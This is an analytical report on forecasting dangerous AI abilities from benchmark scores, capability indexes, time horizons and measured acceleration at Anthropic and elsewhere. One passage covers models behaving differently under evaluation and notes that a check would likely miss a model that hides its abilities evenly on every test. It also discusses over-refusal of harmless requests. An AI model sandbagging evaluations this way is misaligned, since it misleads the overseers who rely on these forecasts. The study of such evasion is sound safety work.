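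The experiments suggest that the simple abilities they cover appear at different times. Baherwani and colleagues found that even different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different times within a single run. By contrast, Howe found that induction appeared between the same two neighbouring checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, in all five Pythia model suites tested. This may reflect a common threshold, but the checkpoints are too far apart to reveal any differences in timing within that interval.

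The two accounts can be combined. Larger models learn the relevant patterns sooner on average, and they also have lower loss, so a broad improvement makes a new ability more likely. But it is little help in predicting which ability will appear or when. A precursor specific to the ability should predict this better, and in Howe's networks it gave nearly twenty times as much warning as loss did.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia models, the attention heads that mattered for different examples of copying overlapped several times more than expected by chance. If many abilities used one circuit, they would all improve when it formed, which would look like a joint jump across unrelated tasks. A dangerous ability that needed only that circuit would appear in the same jump, without warning. The jump would come first only if the dangerous ability also needed something that formed later.

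### How far small models carry

The largest Pythia model in these experiments has less than a four-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, which is an old model. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Chance mattered less as models grew, in both Pythia and Qwen, so today's largest models surely all learn to copy a sequence. But forecasters care about abilities at the limit of what the largest models can do, and the small models were most unpredictable at the limit of what they could do.

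Breaking into a computer system also depends on far more than one attention pattern. If it required ten separate circuits, a model would gain the ability only when the last one formed, and nine precursors would have passed without the danger appearing. The last circuit to form might vary from run to run. Developers also add many skills after pretraining by rewarding models for completing tasks, and neither the Pythia experiments nor Howe's cover that stage.

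The experiments are more useful as counterexamples than as measurements. They show that models with the same general loss can differ in a specific ability, and that a signal can track an ability almost perfectly and still give no useful warning. Both findings are good reasons to distrust a warning based only on breadth. But the 15% lead and the false-alarm rates come from tiny networks and one ability with a known precursor. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that a developer training a single frontier model has no runs without the ability in which to count false alarms. Howe suggests building a library of models in which the ability is deliberately blocked, which a developer could begin at a much smaller scale than its main training run.

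## Tests of predicting dangerous abilities from general scores

Only a developer can look for precursors inside a network during training, so outsiders have to forecast from published scores. They can test a forecasting method by fitting it to some past models and checking how closely it predicts the withheld scores of others.

The difficulty of a prediction test depends heavily on which scores the researcher hides. If the researcher hides 40% of models at random, most of the hidden models have both older and newer neighbours in the remaining data, so even a method that uses only release dates will do well by filling gaps. Hiding the strongest models makes the test harder because the method has to extrapolate beyond the levels of ability in its data. Hiding every model released after a certain date makes it harder still, because later models may come from training methods that did not exist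 before. The same problem arises when forecasting new dangerous abilities.

A good fit also means little without a baseline for comparison. If general scores predict a cyber benchmark with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and release date alone predicts it with an error of 6, the general scores reduce the error by only one point.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

The first strong result came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. They then assumed that the same components determine performance on more complex tasks:

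ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Here *y* is the score on the complex task, and each *S* is the model's value on one component. The researchers fit α and the βs using models that already have scores on the complex task.

In a made-up example with one component, α is −5 and β is 1.5. A model with S = 1 scores 3% on the complex task, one with S = 2 scores 12%, and extrapolating to a much stronger one with S = 4 gives 73%. The forecast is sensitive to β, which is hard to estimate accurately from weak models. If the curve still passes through 12% at S = 2, the forecast for the strong model is 60% when β is 1.2 and 83% when β is 1.8.

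Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Abilities seem to jump within one model family because of gaps between model sizes, and the researchers filled those gaps with dozens of models from different families. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent on multi-step tasks, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

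This was real extrapolation, but it used GPT-4's own scores on the ordinary benchmarks, so nobody could have made the prediction before GPT-4 existed. A developer could avoid this problem by starting from training compute, because the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each model family. If ten times the compute adds 1 to S in the example, a model with 100 times the compute of the S = 2 model should reach S = 4. The developer could then predict a score of about 73% before training started, if the recipe stayed the same.

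The method also predicted the gains that stronger models would get from step-by-step prompting. This partly addresses the worry that somebody will draw a new ability out of a model months after its release, but only for techniques that people have already tried on weaker models.

Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability drove agent performance. A forecaster interested in agents would have had good reason to watch programming scores in particular. The result gives little support to counting how many unrelated domains improved.

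### Hiding a whole benchmark

Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and also found that several dimensions predicted its scores better than one did. The test compared five predictors, starting with the simplest: release timing and scale alone, a model's average score, the first factor, three factors, and the three factors with other details about the model. For each prediction, Zhu re-estimated the factors without the hidden benchmark or the models set aside for testing, so that no information about the answers could leak into the factors.

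On the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, using three factors instead of one improved prediction by 1.9% to 5.5% of a benchmark's variance (95% interval). With linear methods, every number of factors from two to five predicted better than one. Decision-tree methods reversed this result, which is a reason for caution, but the linear methods predicted better overall, so their result probably deserves more weight.

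Predicting hidden scores is still easier than forecasting. All the models came from one snapshot of a leaderboard, so newer models could help predict older ones. The fitting data might also include a close relative of a hidden entry, such as the same model at another reasoning setting. When Zhu hid one benchmark of paid work, the other three stayed among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four would have been a sharper test. An equivalent test for cyberattack would hide every cyber benchmark and predict the scores from mathematics, science and other unrelated benchmarks. This would also avoid the circularity of forecasting exploits from exploit scores.

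### From a capability index to a time horizon

A benchmark percentage is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed human experts on software and research tasks so that they could express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

Ho and colleagues used their capability index, *C*, to predict this horizon. Their fitted line is

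time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a *C* of 2.65, which gives a prediction of 181 minutes. METR measured 137 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

The index explained 85% of the variation in horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is surprising because SWE-bench Verified and most of METR's tasks both involve software, but with so few models it could be chance. Combining benchmarks seems to protect forecasters from relying on one that happens to predict poorly, which is a modest argument for looking at many scores together.

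An R² of 0.85 also leaves substantial error. If horizons are spread evenly over a thousandfold range on a logarithmic scale, a typical prediction is too high or too low by a factor of 2.2. At a doubling time of four months, that is between four and five months of progress. Ho and colleagues compared the index with single benchmarks but not with release date, which would have been a harder baseline to beat because METR's horizon had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for years.

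### Forecasts that have come due

Several published forecasts of agent ability could be checked by late 2026, and those for 2025 were mostly too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% that August, so it had risen about half as far as predicted. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of 8 hours by the same month, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

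In 2026 the errors went the other way, toward underestimation. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In November, Faisal (2026) relayed a report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. That is about Cotra's 80th percentile, with more than a month of the year left.

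These forecasters mostly extended the trend of the test they wanted to predict. To see whether a general index would have done better, one can start from GPT-5's measured 137 minutes in August 2025 and apply different growth rates to the 13 months before Astra's launch. The two doubling times are ryan_greenblatt's estimates for the long run and for 2025. The index row uses Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.55 units a year.

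| Basis of the forecast | Growth in 13 months | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days | 3.7 times | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days | 7.6 times | 17 hours |
| Capability index | 9.0 times | 21 hours |
| Reported for Astra | about 17 times | about 40 hours |

The index would have given the closest forecast, but only slightly closer than a straight extrapolation of the 2025 trend, and both were too low by about half. Even the top of the paper's confidence interval for the growth rate gives only 33 hours. The general scores would have added very little to a forecast based on the date alone.

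The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between and the estimates are imprecise. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, since few tasks in the old set were long enough to challenge the model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how fast the horizon is growing, but much less confident about when it will pass a particular length, such as the time an expert needs for a serious intrusion.

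The same problem affects longer forecasts. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their index to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Real work inside the companies

In November 2026 the debate turned to whether horizons on test tasks carry over to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own research and where they remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported some of its figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference (running a trained model). A single capability score would not show this variation.

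Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's when Naam matched the index to the models concerned. Using the best model available on September 1 instead gave an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

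An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length, and Naam considers the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. In older results on METR's tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If 15% of the tasks became impossible, the model would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Assuming success follows METR's usual S-shaped curve, the 80% horizon would drop to less than five minutes and the 50% horizon only to 88, with no change in the model's ability.

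The gap remains at 50% success. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is probably two or three hours. Their 50% horizon on METR's tasks is 40 hours, around fifteen times as long.

A constant gap would be easy to correct for. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, so a fifteenfold gap would mean that real work lags the tests by about 14 months. But Naam observes a more serious problem, which is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, general scores will overstate progress on real work by more each month. Four months is a short record, and staff may well give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

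### Tasks that need judgement

METR had been looking for the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR's new tasks included some on which a computer cannot check success, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

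The results on evaluation design are somewhat hard to interpret. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The way models are trained may explain the difference. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check in large numbers. Choosing a research direction is harder to reward this way because success may take months to show. Most benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check, so a capability index mainly reflects the kind of work that training improves most.

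A rise in general scores probably carries over to cyberattack ability fairly well, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Automating AI research depends more on judgement, so an index could rise steeply while the models remained poor at deciding which experiments to run.

### Hazardous knowledge and willingness to help

The closest thing to a test of whether general scores predict biological and chemical weapons abilities is a study of knowledge. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety actually measure general capability. They took the first principal component of ordinary benchmark scores as each model's capability and correlated it with scores on many safety benchmarks, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber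 attacks. More capable models scored much higher on WMDP, so general capability was a good predictor of this kind of knowledge.

This correlation is roughly what one would expect, since a model that has learned a lot of biology will have learned some of the dangerous parts too, and WMDP has the same format as ordinary knowledge tests. The correlation gives no advance warning, and lack of knowledge is only one of the obstacles to building a weapon.

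A model that knows how to do something harmful may still refuse to help. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 models on eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. They used nearly the same formula as the capability index, but applied it to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. This gave each model a score on each benchmark that accounts for differences in question difficulty.

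A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in these scores and fit badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless requests that merely look harmful. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a benchmark of the harmless ones, where answering scores higher. If general ability were behind the refusals, models that were better at turning down harmful requests should also have been better at recognising harmless ones. The results suggest instead that refusal rates largely reflect how strict the developer has made the model. A developer can change that strictness without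 changing what the model is able to do, and somebody who removes the safeguards can reverse it. Forecasts of dangerous ability therefore have to use scores from models that are trying to complete the task.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be especially cautious under evaluation, in some cases only for certain kinds of request. The resulting answers formed improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. A statistical check flagged at least 80% of the selective cases, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Detecting a model that shifts all its answers by the same amount requires an earlier measurement for comparison. The check would therefore probably miss a model that hid its abilities evenly on every test from the start, and the forecast would be too low.

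### Abilities for which no test exists

All the successful predictions were of performance on a known test. Ruan and colleagues could calculate α and β only because weaker models already had scores on the agent tasks. Ho and colleagues needed METR's horizons for most of their models. Even Zhu's hidden benchmarks were only partly hidden, because the method used other models' scores on each benchmark to estimate how the factors relate to it. If nobody has written a test for an ability, a forecaster can predict a model's general level accurately and still not know what level the ability requires.

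Forecasters can roughly estimate when models will gain an ability from how long the task takes a human. Suppose specialists think a certain kind of intrusion would take an expert 160 hours, and nobody has tested a model on anything similar. If models have a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, they would have an even chance of success after two doublings, or about seven months. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon would move that date by about four months either way. If the intrusion is more like OpenAI's internal work than like METR's tasks, the fifteenfold gap adds another 14 months. The ability could therefore be three months to two years away.

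Another broad rise in ordinary scores would barely narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty is about how the intrusion compares with the tasks in the tests. Timing experts on similar intrusions, or testing current models on parts of such an intrusion, would help more.

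## Measurements of acceleration in combined capability indexes

Extending a capability index at a constant rate gives a time horizon for September 2026 about half as long as the reported one, so it matters whether progress has sped up. A forecaster who noticed a faster pace early could move every expected date earlier, including those for dangerous abilities.

### Measuring a change of pace

To look for a change in pace, an analyst plots the index of each record-setting model against its release date and fits one straight line. The analyst then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint, the supposed date of the change. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by that of the earlier one.

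Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and the six models score 100, 105, 110, 115, 125 and 135. The best-fitting single line rises by 13.7 points a year and overshoots the fourth model's score by 3.4 points. Two lines that meet at the fourth model fit exactly, with slopes of 10 and 20 points a year, so the slope ratio is 2. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if the rate of improvement has not changed, so analysts usually add a penalty for the extra complexity before concluding that progress sped up.

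Only two of these models came after the breakpoint. The ratio would be 1.5 if the last one had scored 130 instead of 135, and 2.5 if it had scored 140. An error of 5 points in one score can therefore change whether progress seems to have doubled.

A single jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose a developer releases models quarterly and they improve by 15 points a year. One model lands 6 points above that trend, and later models keep the extra 6 points but improve at the old rate. The slope ratio is 2.6 when the unusual model comes out and falls to 1.3 after a year. When the model is released, the slope ratio isn't enough to distinguish a joint above-trend jump from the start of a faster trend.

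### How soon an acceleration shows

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly this method detects an acceleration by simulating models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster. They generated benchmark scores from the simulated capabilities, estimated the index from those scores alone, and used the fitting procedure to choose the breakpoint. When every model accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

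Noise had the largest effect on how long it took to detect an acceleration. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Larger accelerations were hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

The trade-off for this speed is the 38% false-alarm rate. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

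On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for an alarm. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar change in METR's time horizon, whose doubling time shortened from seven months to four.

The bend in April 2024 probably wasn't an early warning of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released several months later. Someone extrapolating the index in September 2024 would still have underestimated the following year's progress. The early date could also come from fitting a line that can change slope but can't jump. If capability jumps and then grows faster, such a line has to bend too soon. With the slopes Ho and colleagues measured, a sudden rise of 0.14 units in September would move the bend back to about April.

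### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line is only one way to describe faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The study applied them to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

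The researchers used expanding-window tests, which imitate forecasting. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit the whole history, because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly.

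On the first three measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and all other models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI changed which releases it counted, and when it filled in values between releases so that more frequent launches would not look like faster progress. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on any one measure, so the data show that progress sped up but not whether it will keep speeding up.

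The second line was no help in predicting the arrival of reasoning models, since nobody could fit it until some existed.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, while recent training has focused on other ways of working. The test could also have missed a real acceleration, because only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models.

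The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately targeted and which suit reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). The measures also overlap, because both the ECI and the mathematics index include FrontierMath, so their agreement is weaker evidence of broad acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be. WeirdML, which did not show acceleration, is also a programming test, so the speed-up may not extend to all of programming.

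### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the AECI in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally because of its skill at cyberattacks. The index covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of scores, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with the public ECI.

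Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and scores near the ceiling barely change with capability, so its position on the scale was uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but it can't detect a bias towards coding across the whole set.

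Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview on its frontier and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of the jump, gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios in index points per year.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Record-setting models after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
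| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 1 |

The higher ratio depends on a single new model. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, so a slope of 67.4 points per year means a gain of 11.2 points, which would have taken between eight and nine months at the old pace. If its true score were 3 points lower, the ratio would fall to 3.1, and if it were 3 points higher, the ratio would rise to 5.4. If Anthropic had published the same score a month later, the ratio would have been 2.9.

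Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. Removing families of benchmarks left the slope ratio relatively stable, but Anthropic still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

The acceleration seemed to end with the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and well within the usual error.

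Model size may explain the contrast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. If so, the jump could have come from an unusually large training run, and Opus 4.7 would provide little evidence about how fast the larger models are improving.

Opus 4.7 did not change the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the method uses only models that set a record. This rule keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend. But a high ratio would also stay the same through a run of disappointing releases, until a model set a new record. One of Epoch AI's versions of the data avoids this by carrying the best score forward every day, so a long wait for a new record counts as slower progress.

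### One company or the whole industry

Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's own trend, but it is harder to tell whether it was above the industry's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. Naam tried to convert the model's score to the public scale, but any conversion relies on the few models and tests the two indexes share.

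The public index suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. In a November 2026 post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argued that the industry's acceleration two years earlier came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold increase in the industry's pace.

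The industry's best score can rise more slowly than the best score of a developer that is accelerating. Suppose one developer improves steadily by 14 points a year, and a rival 8 points behind doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year. The rival takes the lead after about seven months and finishes the year 6 points ahead. The rival's slope ratio is 2, but the industry's best score has risen by 20 points instead of 14, a ratio of 1.4.

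nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change could be the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models that OpenAI had already made, arriving a year later. If so, a forecaster should not read it as the start of an ever-faster trend. The industry would have speeded up once, company by company, and could continue at the new pace.

### METR's estimate

METR's staff then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

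Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which assumes that one way of analysing the data is right. METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

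When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. nostalgebraist's account suggests another explanation, that OpenAI's models may have already been improving faster in 2024. A comparison period that starts in March 2024 would then include much of that faster growth, making any later change look smaller.

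The new estimate is close to the lower of the two ratios from April. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts METR's trend at about 29 points a year, almost the same as the 28.8 that Anthropic got with the break at Opus 4.5. A few more months of releases showed that the slope of 67.4, which rested on one model, did not last and that Opus 4.7's apparent return to the old trend was just as misleading.

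It is unclear whether the change is a jump, a faster pace or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay refitted METR's chart with a different set of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well, but adds that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise.

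Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers have mainly the AECI to check them against.

### What caused the acceleration

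An acceleration could itself be a sign of danger if AI is causing it, because automating AI research is one of the capabilities safety teams worry about. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains behind Mythos Preview to human research. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but thought other factors had contributed to the change in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

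On September 22, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This could be consistent with METR's findings. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is less than double.

The share of the acceleration due to AI is hard to check because nobody knows how much researchers' productivity has to rise to double the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic's technical staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company estimated that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold improvement, roughly ten times what the staff reported.

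*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) arrives at a much lower figure, about 10-fold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress; Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the experiments do not increase, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

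Anthropic's staff now informally report that their productivity has improved about 12-fold, according to Cotra. That would be enough to double the rate of progress by Cotra's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's earlier estimate. Self-reported productivity is also weak evidence, so the cause of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

If AI is causing the acceleration, the index shows it late, because models have to speed up research first, and that research has to produce a better model before the index rises. Anthropic made this point about its own measurement in April, noting that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflected the contribution of earlier models. For the automation of AI research, an accelerating index would therefore confirm an ability that earlier models already had.

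### Acceleration without breadth

A capability index can speed up even when most abilities do not. Suppose scores in every domain rise by 10 points a year until developers find a better way to train models on mathematics and coding. Scores in those two domains then rise by 25 points a year, while the others continue at 10. The average score now rises faster, and how much faster depends on the share of benchmarks that test mathematics and coding. A capability index is not a simple average, but it also depends on the mix of benchmarks.

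| Share of benchmarks in mathematics and coding | Average rise before | Average rise after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 13.75 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| 75% | 10 | 21.25 | 2.1 |

The models are identical in all three rows. An analyst using the last set of benchmarks would report that the rate of progress had doubled, and the slope ratio would not show that the other domains were still improving at their old rate.

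Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's have disagreed, which may be because they weight skills differently. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research. That is sensible for tracking that danger, but it uses the index as a measure of particular skills. Lorica similarly notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

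Improvement can also be broad without accelerating. If every domain kept rising by 10 points a year, improvement would be as broad as possible, but the slope ratio would be exactly 1. A forecaster who wants to know about both breadth and acceleration therefore has to measure them separately.

Comparing the index with pretraining loss might help identify the source of an acceleration. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), after OpenAI had published its own. Kaplan stresses that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. If the index accelerated while the loss kept falling at its old pace, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause, and the gains would probably be concentrated in the skills it rewards. If the loss also began to fall faster,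 a general improvement would be more plausible.

The direct approach is to calculate a slope ratio for each domain and report it next to the combined one, as Epoch AI did in a limited way with its mathematics index and WeirdML. Each ratio would rest on fewer benchmarks than the combined index and would be even more sensitive to a single release. Only Anthropic or evaluators with access to its data could calculate these ratios for the AECI, because most of the benchmarks are internal.

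## The record of past model releases

By late 2026, AI companies had released enough major models to check whether broad jumps in benchmark scores came before new dangerous abilities. Because the history is so short, researchers can easily find the pattern they expect, so they have to set the rule for classifying releases before they examine the cases.

### A rule for classifying releases

Here, a release is a broad jump if it is at least three months ahead of the trend on an index that combines many benchmarks and beats expectations in at least three domains, such as mathematics, coding and science. A release brings a new dangerous ability if its developer or an official evaluator reports the ability for the first time, or if the developer, for the first time, cannot rule it out and adds safeguards. Each developer's first case counts separately.

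The index values for models up to GPT-5 come from Ho and colleagues. At their trend of 0.55 units a year, three months of progress is about 0.14 units. The measure for later Claude models is the AECI.

| Release | Broad jump? | New dangerous ability? | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Probably | No thresholds existed | Cannot be classified |
| First reasoning models (September 2024) | Yes, about 5 months ahead | No | Jump first, biological safeguards 8 to 10 months later |
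| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | No | Anthropic could not rule out help with biological weapons | Safeguards without a jump |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No | OpenAI's first High rating in biology | Safeguards without a jump |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | No, same rating as ChatGPT agent | Neither |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | No | No, but some skill at exploits | Partial skill two months before Mythos Preview |
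| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Unclear | OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity | Cannot be classified |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes, about 5 months ahead | Yes, in cybersecurity | Both in the same release |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | No, less than a month ahead | No | Neither |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Unclear | No | Cannot be classified |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No, combined index almost flat | Yes, OpenAI's first Critical rating in cybersecurity | Ability without a jump in the index |

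GPT-4 provides little evidence on this question because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities when it was released. It was probably a broad jump, since Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released four months later, scored only 1.40 to GPT-4's 1.60.

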